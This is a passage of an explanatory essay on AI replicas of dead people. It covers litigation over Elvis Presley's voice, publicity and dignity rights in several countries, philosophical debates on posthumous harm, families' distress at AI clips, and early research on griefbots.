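The plaintiffs want damages, an injunction against further infringement, a full record of the training data, and an order that Suno destroy unauthorized copies of their works, including those in its datasets. So puts the number of works at 859. Federal law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful, so the theoretical maximum for copying them is:

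859 works × $150,000 = $128.85 million

Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style, sued Suno the same day through the same lawyers. The two sets of plaintiffs are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

The ELVIS Act has no comparable award per song. To recover money for the use of Presley's voice, the plaintiffs would have to prove what they lost or what Suno earned from it, which is difficult when he is one of thousands of artists whose music may have shaped the model. They therefore have reason to focus on copyright, even though other estates would most like a court to decide the voice claim.

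The copyright claims will probably survive an early challenge. Similar claims by independent musicians against Suno survived a motion to dismiss, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026), although the musicians lost a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection statute. The larger dispute will be over fair use, which Suno has relied on in earlier cases.

Two weeks before suing Suno, Presley's rights holders had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on 274 songs. Kreps (2026), in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*, puts the amount at stake at $41 million, close to 274 times the same $150,000 maximum. That suit is about the songs, so it is unlikely to produce a ruling on Presley's voice.

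### Section 230 and the companies in between

An estate that can't find the maker of a clip, or can't afford to sue them, may want to sue the platform that hosts the clip. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, often blocks such suits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger uploads a video of a dead actor, the platform can argue that the estate's claim is against the stranger.

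Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". This exception clearly covers copyright claims, but courts disagree about whether it covers right of publicity claims, because that right usually comes from state law.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit read Section 230's intellectual property exception to cover only federal claims, because it worried that online services would otherwise face fifty different sets of state rules. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television newscaster, had sued over the use of her photograph in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court held, two to one, that her state publicity claim was an intellectual property claim and could go ahead. It noted that the exception applies to "any law" and that states have long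 protected intellectual property too.

The Third Circuit's reading is closer to the words of the statute, but the Ninth Circuit's matters more in practice because so many technology companies are in California. The same clip and state-law right could give an estate a claim against a platform in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. A federal replica right would solve most of this problem, since even the Ninth Circuit allows federal intellectual property claims against platforms.

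Presley's rights holders sued in the Ninth Circuit, so Suno could try to use *CCBill* against their voice claims. But Section 230 does not protect a company for material it helped create, even in part, so Suno would first have to show that someone else provided the vocals. That is hard to argue, because a user types a few words and Suno's model produces the singing. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI would fall outside the law's protection, but the Court did not decide the point. An AI company that generates a replica therefore has a weaker Section 230 defense than a video site that only hosts it, and a company that does both may be protected only for the hosting.

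### Why so few cases reach judgment

Most disputes end when the estate gets the depiction removed. In April 2024 Drake released "Taylor Made Freestyle", which used an AI imitation of the rapper Tupac Shakur, who was killed in 1996. Shakur's estate sent a letter threatening to sue, and Drake took the song down within days, so no court ruled on the estate's claims.

A lawsuit is more likely to end in a license when the company being sued has money and a continuing business. Suno settled with Warner Music Group in November 2025 and signed a licensing deal. Presley's rights holders already license his name and face as a business, so they may well accept a similar arrangement. Such deals can leave open whether the license covers a performer's likeness. Isbell's side argues that a record company's power to license a recording does not by itself include the performer's identity, and a dead singer's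 heirs could make the same argument about a deal between Suno and the singer's old label.

Anonymous makers are harder to pursue. A copyright owner can get a subpoena for an uploader's identity from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit, but someone who holds only publicity rights generally has to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order the platform to identify the uploader. Many judges first require some evidence that the claim is sound, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. Once identified, the uploader may have no money or may live abroad, where an American judgment is difficult to collect.

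Suing a maker who is easy to find can also be risky. In California, someone sued over speech on a public issue can ask for an early ruling, and the plaintiff must then show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success. A plaintiff who fails usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees. Olivia de Havilland lost her case against FX this way. An agency with hundreds of dead clients can absorb those fees, but they could wipe out a forgotten actor's modest estate.

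Many families cannot bring a likeness claim because their relative was domiciled at death in a state that does not protect likeness after death, or was not famous enough to be covered by the local statute. In other cases, the family made the depiction itself, so no rights holder has reason to sue. One example is the AI video of a shooting victim played at an Arizona sentencing in 2025.

The few existing rulings bind very few people. A settlement binds only those who sign it, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges. Even a final victory for Presley's rights holders on their voice claims would be a federal court's interpretation of Tennessee law. Tennessee's courts could reject that interpretation, as one of them did in 1987 with the Sixth Circuit's earlier ruling on Presley.

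## Dignity after death, in ethics and in law

The suits over Carlin, Cushing and Presley were about licenses, promises and copying, and each plaintiff claimed its own loss. A separate question is whether a replica can wrong the dead person, even if it costs nobody money and upsets nobody living. The answer matters for the law because a right that protects dignity works differently from one that protects an asset.

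Three invented cases help to separate the possible answers:

- A stranger makes a humiliating video of a dead nurse for his own amusement. Nobody who knew her ever sees it or hears about it.
- An actress who left no family wrote that she never wanted a replica of herself. A studio makes one anyway, and the performance is flattering.
- A website uses a portrait of a woman who died 300 years ago to put her in a degrading scene.

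### Does harm need someone to harm?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad for us lies in sensation and the dead have none. He was writing about death itself, but his reasoning also covers whatever other people do afterward:

1. An event can harm a person only if there is a subject for it to harm.
2. A dead person is no longer a subject.
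3. Therefore nothing that happens after a person's death can harm that person.

If this is right, none of the three replicas harms the person it imitates. People who believe in an afterlife will reject the second premise, but most philosophers in this debate assume that death is the end and argue mainly about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs Epicurus's case from two further assumptions, that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves and that anything else is good or bad for us only if it causes such experiences.

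The usual objection is that something can also be bad for us because of what it prevents. A patient who lies unconscious through a joyful occasion misses something, even if she never feels pain about it. Many philosophers think death is bad for the same reason, since it cuts off good years. But the studio's replica takes no pleasure away from the actress, because she was not going to have any more. To show that the studio harms her, one has to argue that things can be bad for people without affecting their experiences at all.

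### Interests that outlast a life

Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that people can be harmed after they die. Suppose a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are always polite to his face. He never finds out, yet most people would say that something bad has happened to him. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for us. He used the same reasoning to argue that someone who breaks a deathbed promise injures the person who has died.

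Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, developed this into an account of interests. He pointed out that we can get what we want without feeling satisfied, because it can happen without our knowledge. He imagined someone spreading lies about him in a remote part of the country, so that hundreds of people despised him and he never learned of it. Feinberg thought the lies would harm his interest in a good name. He then imagined an enemy who waited until Feinberg was dead and forged documents to prove that he had been an adulterer and a plagiarist. He saw no reason why his death should make the forgeries harmless if the distant lies could harm him without his knowledge.

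It is still unclear who the victim is. Feinberg at first suggested that the harm falls on the interest itself, which is hard to understand once nobody has that interest. In 1984 George Pitcher gave a better answer, which Feinberg adopted. He said the victim is the person as she was before she died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitcher held that slandering a dead man makes it true that his reputation was going to suffer, and that this harms him during the time in his life when he wanted to keep his good name.

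Critics suspected Pitcher of making causes work backward in time. He replied that if the world blew up during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would not change Reagan retroactively. Similarly, the replica does not alter anything the actress did or felt, but it makes her a person whose refusal the studio was going to ignore.

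Pitcher's account suits the actress best. She had a wish about her own face and voice, and a flattering replica defeats it as completely as a cruel one. The nurse's case depends on what she wanted. If she cared about her reputation, a video that nobody else sees does not damage it, but if she wanted nobody to degrade her, the stranger has harmed her even in secret. The account has most trouble with the woman who died 300 years ago, because it gives no reason why the harm would lessen over time. She presumably wanted to keep her dignity as much as the nurse did, and time doesn't change what she wanted. One can reply that the living have strong reasons to speak freely about distant history, but those are reasons to allow the website despite the harm.

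Dorothy Grover and David Velleman suggested instead that later events can change the quality or meaning of what someone did while alive. For example, if an army used a replica of a pacifist singer to attract recruits, that might change what her songs had meant. This view explains why a public replica seems worse than a secret one. But it also implies that a good enough replica could improve an actress's life against her wishes, which seems wrong.

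The simplest objection to Pitcher is that his notion of harm covers too much. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* points out that if harming people just means causing something contrary to their interests, a teacher can harm a student by grading fairly, and people harm their partners by leaving them. Derek Parfit raised a similar problem about desires. If I meet a stranger on a train, hope she succeeds and never hear of her again, her success years later does not make my life go better.

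These objections do not refute the claim that the studio wrongs the actress, but they show that it depends on her having had authority over new performances by her own face. She arguably did, whereas the student had no authority over his grade and Parfit's traveler had no claim on the stranger's career. Without that authority, her case is no different from that of any dead person whose hopes were not fulfilled. Pitcher's theory can explain how someone who has died can be wronged, but not which wishes other people have to respect.

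It is also hard to say when the harm occurs. Philosophy Now gives the example of Mrs. White, whose business fails after her death. It would be absurd to say the failure harmed her on the day it happened, since she no longer existed. Pitcher has to say it harmed her years earlier, while the business was thriving. Some philosophers deny that every harm has a date. On their view, it can be timelessly true that a life went worse than it might have, just as it is timelessly true that six is less than seven. I think this is the better answer, since little in the actress's complaint depends on a date.

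### Wrongs that harm nobody

Ernest Partridge rejected all of this in 1981, writing that "After death no events can alter a moment of a person's life" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He accepted Feinberg's argument that there is no relevant difference between slandering the dead and slandering a living person whom the lies never affect, but concluded from it that the living person is not harmed either. He admitted that this sounds absurd, and suggested that it does because we find it hard to believe, when we imagine the distant lies, that they will never get back to the victim, and because we as readers know about them even though he does not.

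Partridge still thought it wrong to slander the dead or ignore their wills. He appealed to a kind of social contract, in which we respect the wishes of the dead to keep up a practice on which we all rely. Alfred Nobel, for example, could leave his fortune to fund prizes because he expected later generations to carry out his wishes. If people felt free to overturn wills, nobody could plan for what happens after their own death.

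This argument strongly supports the actress, because her written refusal is much like a will. It works less well for the nurse, because a video that stays secret does not weaken anyone's trust in the practice. Partridge would have to object instead to a general rule permitting such videos, which people would know about. The argument is weakest for the woman who died 300 years ago, since few people make plans that depend on how strangers will treat them in 2326.

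Joan Callahan also denied, in 1987, that the dead can be harmed. She thought we find the idea convincing because we picture the dead as the living people they used to be. In her view, good reasons to carry out their wishes usually come from other considerations, such as what living beneficiaries are owed or the value of what the person wanted done. The actress left no beneficiaries, so on Callahan's view we would need some independent reason to think her refusal worth honoring.

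James Stacey Taylor goes further than Partridge and denies that the dead can be either harmed or wronged. If he is right, the objection to a replica has to come from somebody alive, and in the actress's case it is not obvious who that is. Taylor's view still allows for laws that protect people's wishes after death, because the living may be happier knowing such laws exist.

### From corpses to digital remains

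Most people think it is wrong to use a corpse as a prop for jokes, without first asking whether the dead person had views about it or whether the family will find out. This suggests that we can owe the dead respect even if we can't show that disrespect harms them. The Common Reader's *What Do We Owe Our Dead?* offers an explanation it credits to Aristotle: how we treat the dead reflects our own character, and honoring them is a way to practice gratitude and loyalty. On this view, the stranger who made the nurse's video would be at fault for what he did in private, whether or not it harmed her interests.

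Respect for a body also depends partly on what the person wanted. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham asked for his body to be preserved and displayed in a glass case, and his friends obliged. Displaying it would have been a desecration if he had asked for a burial.

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi extended this thinking to data in 2018. They described the messages, photos and profiles a person leaves behind as an informational corpse, which has value in itself and should not be treated by companies merely as a source of profit. They modeled their approach on the code of ethics museums follow when exhibiting human remains. Under such a code, curators should respect the dignity of the remains even if nobody knows whose they were and no descendants are left to complain. Companies that re-create the dead would similarly have to tell customers in advance how their data might appear after death, and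 could not present someone as radically different from the person they were.

Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, similarly suggest that digital remains deserve respect much as physical remains do. They warn that a user can make a griefbot say things the person would never have agreed to say, in a kind of digital puppetry. Two possible safeguards they mention are limiting an avatar to the person's recorded words and giving the family a veto over what it produces. Neither would have helped the actress, because she had no family to use the veto and a silent replica could have been made from old footage without adding any words.

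The comparison with corpses is strongest for the woman who died 300 years ago, where theories based on interests are most strained. Museums don't treat a skeleton as a toy just because it is old, and the time since her death doesn't excuse the website's operators for treating her likeness as one. The comparison has limits, though. Mistreating a body changes the only one there is, while software can copy a photograph endlessly without altering the original. People have also drawn cruel caricatures of the dead for centuries without anyone thinking of them as grave robbery. A defender of the comparison could say that a replica is closer to a corpse than a caricature is, because it is made from the person's recorded face and voice. That is plausible for the nurse's photos, but less so for a video based on a painter's impression of someone.

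It is also unclear what respect requires for the actress. The studio honored her talent and made her look good, so it may have treated her memory with care, but it did not treat her as someone whose decisions count. I find the second a more convincing account of respect, because it explains why Bentham's friends did nothing wrong. It also brings the respect view close to Partridge's and Pitcher's. Partridge and Pitcher disagree about whether the dead have interests, but all three views support honoring a clear refusal.

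### Can the dead hold rights?

Lawyers also disagree about whether the dead can have rights. According to the will theory of rights, having a right means being able to choose whether to enforce it, waive it or give it away. On this view, the dead have no rights because they cannot choose. According to the interest theory, which Joseph Raz defended, a right protects some part of a person's well-being, so infants and people in comas can have rights too. The theory could include the dead if they have interests that the law can protect.

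American courts have mostly denied the dead a right to privacy. But Smolensky observed in the *Hofstra Law Review* that US judges consistently talk about rights in cases about benefits and harms to the dead. She took this to suggest that social norms lead courts and legislatures to honor the dead, particularly when doing so places little burden on the living.

### Germany's divided right

German courts had to choose between a dead actor's dignity and the freedom of a dead novelist's publisher. Klaus Mann's *Mephisto* (1936) is about an actor who builds his career by accommodating the Nazis. Mann modeled the character on Gustaf Gründgens, one of Germany's best-known actors. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition and won.

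The Federal Constitutional Court split three to three in 1971, so the publisher's challenge failed and the ban stayed in place. The court held that the general right to develop one's personality ends at death, because only a living person can exercise it. But the first article of Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and the court held that the state's duty to protect it continues after death. It added that the need for protection shrinks as memories of the dead person fade. Another publisher published the novel in 1981, and it became a bestseller.

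Chief Justice Bird, by contrast, thought that Valentino's heirs could not stop even a fictional account of his life, and a US court today would almost certainly refuse to ban *Mephisto*. The German decision also gives reason for caution about dignity rights, because Gründgens really had prospered under the Nazis and the novel was an early attempt to describe how artists did so.

Germany's highest civil court ruled on the commercial use of a dead person's name and picture in 1999, in a case about Marlene Dietrich, who had died in 1992. The company behind a musical about her life had licensed her name and picture for merchandise, including a special-edition car, and her daughter sued for damages. The court held that the right of personality has two parts. The commercial part passes to the heirs, who can claim damages for unauthorized use but must exercise it in line with the dead person's express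 or presumed wishes. The part that protects dignity does not pass to anyone as property, but someone the dead person chose, or a close relative, can enforce it on their behalf.

According to *Postmortem Privacy*, German law protects commercial interests for no more than ten years after death and dignity for no more than thirty. The thirty-year limit may not be strict, since in 1989 the civil court still protected the name of the painter Emil Nolde, who had died 33 years earlier, against forged signatures on watercolors. German judges will order an offender to stop violating a dead person's dignity, but they have refused to award money for the injury because payment cannot give the victim any satisfaction, a reason consistent with Epicurus's view that the dead feel nothing.

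### China, Denmark and the European Union

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honor, privacy and remains. The surviving spouse, children and parents may sue anyone who violates these protections. If there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead, other close relatives may sue. The article doesn't require the person to have been famous or the use to be commercial. Its list doesn't mention voices, but another article of the code applies the rules on likenesses to voices as far as they fit.

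Article 994 seems well suited to a case that Spitale and Germani describe. Fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him without asking his parents, who said the video "exposed scars." His parents could rely on the article without proving that the avatar had market value or that the fans had earned anything from it.

China has separate rules for people whom the state regards as heroes and martyrs. If they have no close relatives, or the relatives do not sue, public prosecutors can bring a case. This protects dead people who have nobody to sue for them, but it also lets the government decide which criticisms of historical figures count as insults.

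In 2025, Denmark's government proposed making it unlawful to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone's face, voice or other personal features without consent, with an exception for satire and parody. The protection would cover everyone and last for 50 years after death. Ministers presented it as a right to one's own body and voice, which suggests a basis in dignity, but they placed it in the Copyright Act and gave it a fixed term, as if it were property. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. These terms come from the 2025 draft and may differ from the current Danish Copyright Act.

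The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to the personal data of the dead, but member states may make their own rules (Recital 27, in the preamble). Denmark extended data protection to ten years after death in 2018. France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after they die.

In a country without such a rule, a company can build a griefbot from a dead man's emails without facing any claim under the regulation on his behalf. But the names, messages and secrets of living people who wrote to him are still personal data, so the company may need a lawful reason to process their half of the correspondence. Spitale and Germani note that griefbot services often let users upload whatever chat logs they have, without clear legal guidelines.

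### Two American proposals

*A Right to Be Left Dead* argues against basing a new American right on dignity. Dignity claims mostly end at death, while property usually passes to heirs. Lawmakers can still limit inheritance when it leads to bad results. Where US law does recognize dignity after death, the protection tends to be short. Rhode Island, for example, allows claims over a defamatory obituary only if it was published within three months of the death.

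The article therefore proposes a property right in digital performances, limited to twenty years. This would give a studio enough time to finish a film after an actor dies and give heirs a reason to collect old recordings before they decay. It argues that a longer right would keep the same stars in circulation when each generation should be making something new. People could also give up the right and let anyone use their likeness. One suggested way to do this is a small annual fee that heirs could stop paying.

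For vicious replicas, the article relies on existing claims for the intentional infliction of emotional distress. Those claims belong to the relatives and require outrageous conduct, so they would not protect the actress, who had no family and whose replica was flattering. Her property right would protect her for twenty years because she had performed for money. A teacher who had refused all publicity would have no property right, because the article keeps the requirement of commercial use during life, which Justice Hill rejected in the King case. The article acknowledges this gap and justifies it on the ground that the dead can no longer feel embarrassed.

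*Postmortem Privacy* also regards the interests of the dead as a weak basis for legal rights. Nobody can know what a dead person would think about new technology or changed customs, and their representatives may have motives of their own. The article finds a better basis in the interests of the living, who care how others will treat them after death and may speak and create more freely if they trust that someone will respect their wishes. This is close to Partridge's argument about Nobel. Relatives and society also have interests.

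The practical proposals that follow are very different from current publicity law. The right would cover everyone, whether or not their identity had commercial value. Unrelated companies could not acquire it to profit from the dead. If someone left no written instructions, the heirs might have to prove that person's likely wishes by clear and convincing evidence. Relatives could not sell a replica over the dead person's known objections.

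### What a dignity right changes

The table sets these rules and proposals beside California's property right. It leaves out the Danish draft.

| Right | Who may sue after death | Can it be sold? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, publicity right | The rights holder, which may be a company | Yes | After 70 years |
| Germany, commercial part | Heirs, bound by the dead person's wishes | Heirs can license it | After 10 years |
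| Germany, dignity part | A chosen person or close relatives | No | As memory fades, usually within about 30 years |
| China, article 994 | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | No | No fixed term, but a close relative must be alive |
| *A Right to Be Left Dead* | Whoever inherits or acquires the right | Yes, or the person can abandon it | After 20 years |
| *Postmortem Privacy* | A chosen representative, relatives or perhaps a court-appointed steward | Not to unrelated companies | Depends on the interest |

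A dignity right usually needs a person to enforce it, which can leave someone like the actress worse off than she would be with a property right. In California, she could have left her publicity rights to a trust with instructions to refuse every replica. In China, nobody could sue for her under article 994 because she had no close relatives. In Germany, she would have been wise to name a friend to enforce her rights. *Postmortem Privacy* suggests that courts could appoint stewards for people who leave nobody behind, much as they appoint conservators for people who cannot manage their own affairs. It also suggests that lawmakers could forbid digital reanimation for a set period after every death, so that protection would not depend on having an advocate.

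When relatives speak for the dead, they may get the dead person's wishes wrong. In *Schuyler v. Curtis*, which New York's highest court decided in 1895, a women's group planned a statue of the philanthropist Mary Hamilton Schuyler to stand beside one of the suffragist Susan B. Anthony. Schuyler's nephew, who was also her stepson, sued to stop it, claiming that she had been a retiring woman who would have hated the honor. Under questioning, he showed little knowledge of her public work, and people who knew her well testified that she would have been pleased. He lost, mainly because the court held that her right to privacy had died with her. He might have won if relatives could enforce a dead person's right to dignity on their word alone, which is the best argument for requiring evidence of what the dead person wanted.

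Whether a right can be sold matters most when the dead person had firm views. The model Bettie Page became famous for pin-up and bondage photographs in the 1950s, then left public life in 1957 and devoted herself to religious causes. She later tried unsuccessfully to suppress some of her old films. *Postmortem Privacy* reports that since her death, an unrelated company has controlled her name and likeness and has used them to market sex-related products. If she had a dignity right that nobody could buy, the company would not have that control. But a ban on sales would not by itself stop strangers from using her image. Someone would still have to object and show that the use was degrading or against her wishes.

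Dignity rights also tend to end sooner than property rights. Suppose two famous singers die in December 2026, one domiciled in Los Angeles and the other in Berlin. The Los Angeles singer's rights holder can object to an unlicensed replica in a coffee advertisement until 2096, while the Berlin singer's heirs can object on commercial grounds only until 2036. After that, her relatives probably couldn't stop a tasteful replica in a coffee advertisement, but they might be able to stop one that seriously distorted her life or humiliated her, perhaps until the mid-2050s.

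That result protects her from insult for longer than it protects her right to refuse. This makes sense if dignity after death mainly concerns a person's reputation among those who remember her, but less sense if the wrong lies in overriding her decision, because a refusal does not become consent after ten years. A legislature could separate the two by letting a written refusal last longer than a family's general power to object. None of the rights in the table would still be enforceable for the woman who died 300 years ago, so anyone who wanted to protect her would have to rely on professional ethics like those museums apply to bones.

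## Harm to families and the bereaved

A replica can hurt living people, whether or not it can harm the dead. Strangers may send a family clips it never wanted to see. Relatives may quarrel over a griefbot that one of them has made. Using the griefbot may make grief harder or easier. A rule that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. If any relative could forbid a griefbot, for example, a widow's brother-in-law could block one that comforts her because he dislikes it.

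### Clips made by strangers

On October 6, 2025, a few days after OpenAI released Sora 2, Zelda Williams asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams, who died by suicide in 2014. In the post, which Smith (2025) quotes in *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*, she told the senders to "just stop doing this to him and to me" and said the videos were "NOT what he'd want". Her complaint about her own distress does not depend on whether her father would have approved of them.

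AI depictions were only part of what upset Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda. In October 2021 the actor Jamie Costa posted a five-minute scene in which he played Williams on the day Williams learned that his friend John Belushi had died. It drew nearly 4.5 million views, and many viewers sent it to her. According to The Independent, she praised Costa's talent but said it was "weird" for people to keep spamming her with an impression of her late father on one of his saddest days.

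Bernice King, a daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., replied to Williams's 2025 post on X: "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." Sora users had made fake footage of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Another clip showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. In a third, he wrestled Malcolm X, whose daughter Ilyasah Shabazz also objected, as Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Bernice King's view that many of the depictions "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." This is doubtful as a statement of US law, because the First Amendment protects plenty of foolish speech,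 but it is more convincing as a judgment that the clips had very little value compared with the harm they did her.

Fans of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer who died by suicide in 2016, made an AI avatar of him. His family had objected to such videos in spring 2024. One clip had him tell his fans and parents that he was "not really gone" and was living peacefully elsewhere, according to CGTN (2026). His father, Qiao Kangqiang, compared watching the videos to having salt rubbed into a wound. They were taken down after he complained, but many similar ones stayed up, according to SHINE's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI*. Asia News Network's *AI ‘resurrection’ of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns* (2024) reports that sellers charged 80 to 600 yuan ($11 to $83) for a clip of up to a minute showing a dead star. The family of another singer, Coco Lee, gave platforms and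 video makers seven days to remove AI content about her, saying it had caused her mother significant mental stress.

Families of private people have had the same experience. Drew Crecente discovered that a user of Character.AI, a website for chatting with invented or imitated personalities, had made a chatbot with the name and picture of his murdered daughter, Jennifer. Several people had already chatted with the bot. He recalled looking for "a big flashing red stop button", according to a Washington Post account reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

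These statements come from a handful of relatives, so they cannot show how common such distress is. Families that liked a clip, or never saw one, had little reason to speak to reporters.

### Relatives without legal control

A dead person's children may not hold their parent's publicity rights, because those rights can pass to a company, trust or charity instead. Bernice King asked the public to stop making AI depictions of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., but OpenAI said that it paused them "at King Inc.'s request", according to UATL (2025). King Inc. is the company that manages his estate. Robin Williams left his publicity rights to a charity, the Windfall Foundation, so his daughter does not hold them either.

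If the dead person made no arrangements, who can consent usually depends on legal relationships rather than on how close people were. Suppose a singer in Florida separated from her husband ten years before she died but never divorced him. He is probably still her surviving spouse, and Florida accepts a surviving spouse's consent, so he could license a replica that her children oppose. A partner who had lived with her since the separation would generally inherit nothing without a will. Such rules are practical because a film producer needs to know whom to ask, and a court would have trouble ranking relatives by affection.

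Most replica laws cover only commercial uses or material that someone makes available to the public, so in practice whoever has the password to a private griefbot decides how it is used. If a son builds a chatbot of his mother and only he talks to it, his sister probably cannot stop him, even if she inherited half of the publicity rights.

The companies offer her little help. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public web pages and policies of 93 services, including memorial sites, griefbots, pet memorials and general tools for imitating people. Eighty-two gave little or no information about how to object or get redress: 18 showed no route at all, 12 gave only an email address and 52 had a generic reporting process. Fifty-three of the services relied on the customer's word that they had authority to re-create someone. One researcher did most of the coding. Some companies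 may also have better procedures that they do not publish, but these don't help an outside relative who cannot find them.

Siblings may also disagree about what a parent was like. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed users of griefbots in China. One kept family secrets out of the material she gave her AI grandmother. Another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to become like that. A brother who mainly remembers the sternness might feel that she has replaced their father with someone else.

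Even a replica that the dead person wanted can divide a family. Michael Bommer, a German man with terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of his voice. His wife was unsure whether she would use it after his death. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving affected relatives a right to ask for notice, review, correction or selective removal, but not giving each of them an equal veto. Under such a rule, a sister could have her own letters and photographs removed from a chatbot while her brother kept the rest. This is a sensible compromise, but it would not satisfy her if she objects to the chatbot's existence.

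### What studies say about griefbots and grief

Many mourners keep up a relationship with the person they have lost, for example by visiting the grave, keeping clothes or imagining conversations with them. Psychologists call these relationships continuing bonds. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists benefits that researchers have linked to them, including a chance to say goodbye, settle unfinished business or find reassurance that the dead person is at peace. Mourners often hide these bonds because they fear others will see the bonds as unhealthy. The research is a good reason not to treat every conversation with a griefbot as a symptom. But it mostly concerns photographs, graves and imagined conversations, which cannot give the mourner unexpected replies as a griefbot can.

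Studies of people using griefbots are recent and small. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend, some within the past year and some more than 20 years earlier. Each participant described the dead person's character and way of speaking, then spent about 20 minutes with each of two chatbots. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them ("Her favorite flower was the tulip"). GPT-4 generated the replies, and a researcher checked each one before passing it on, so each took 60 to 90 seconds.

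Most participants preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another found it "almost too real" and preferred the third-person version. Participants cared more about tone than facts, and one man said a single greeting his stepfather would never have used ruined the conversation. Some addressed even the third-person narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa", which is a problem for designers who hope careful wording will keep users at a safe distance. Many participants worried about dependence on such a system, though more for other people than for themselves. One woman found her own session meaningful but feared that her brother would become addicted to looking for answers about the death.

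Li and Lan interviewed 26 people who had talked to a griefbot for between one month and two years, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao. Most reported emotional relief, and one woman called her griefbot a crutch. Another felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the AI version felt like being forgiven, though she knew it was not real.

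The most worrying observation in this research comes from the same study, in which a user showed an AI version of her grandmother an old photograph and it replied with a detailed story about a scarf on a windy day. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the software had invented it. A photograph album can also distort memory by leaving things out, but it does not invent events.

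Neither study measured grief before and after use or compared users with similar mourners who had no griefbot. Grief often eases with time, so even a clear improvement among users would not prove that the software caused it. Manning and colleagues could not have detected dependence in 20 minutes. Li and Lan recruited people from online communities that discuss digital mourning and required at least a month of use, which probably excluded people who found a griefbot horrible and quit after one try.

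Other evidence says less about griefbots themselves:

- *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports interviews about the benefits people expect from griefbots, such as comfort after a sudden death. Expectations are not effects.
- *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* reviews 30 articles and finds reductions in grief and depressive symptoms. But it covers online support groups, therapy and memorials as well as replicas, so its overall findings can't be credited to griefbots.
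- Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI* surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults. Among those who had used AI while grieving, 97 percent reported a positive impact. Empathy sells bereavement support, and the survey asked about AI in general, including practical guidance.
- *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, by the philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann, argues that griefbots can harm mourners by interfering with grief. It is a philosophical argument and not a study of users.

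Some people find griefbots comforting, at least for a while, but nobody yet knows whether they speed up or slow down recovery from grief.

### Joshua Barbeau and the simulated Jessica

The best-known individual case began in September 2020, when Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer near Toronto, found a website called Project December. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died at age 23 of a rare liver disease eight years earlier. Barbeau gave the site a short description of her and samples of her old messages, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produced new replies in her style.

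"Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," Barbeau said, "but your emotions are not an intellectual thing." He compared grief to knots in the body that sometimes come loose if you pull on them the right way. Philosophers have described conversations with simulations of the dead as a game of make-believe. Barbeau's account fits that description fairly well, and it shows that people can know they are pretending and still feel the emotions.

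Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* discusses Jason Fagone's San Francisco Chronicle series, which made the case famous. Fagone worked from Barbeau's saved transcripts and checked some of his memories with another person, so the conversations are well documented. The evidence about their effect on his grief is weaker, because it rests on his own account and no one can know how he would have felt without them. Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that Pereira had authorized the simulation. Barbeau knew her intimately and could judge well whether it sounded like her, but this did not tell him whether she would have wanted it.

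### Therapy, dependence and sales

Hatherley and colleagues argue that replicas could be useful in therapy. Therapists already use an exercise in which a patient speaks to an empty chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, then changes places and answers as that person. Studies have found that it can reduce symptoms of complicated grief. A therapist could introduce a replica after the patient has written a letter and practiced with the chair, then gradually phase it out. Building the replica might also help, much as drawing a portrait of the dead person can, because the patient has to decide what to remember.

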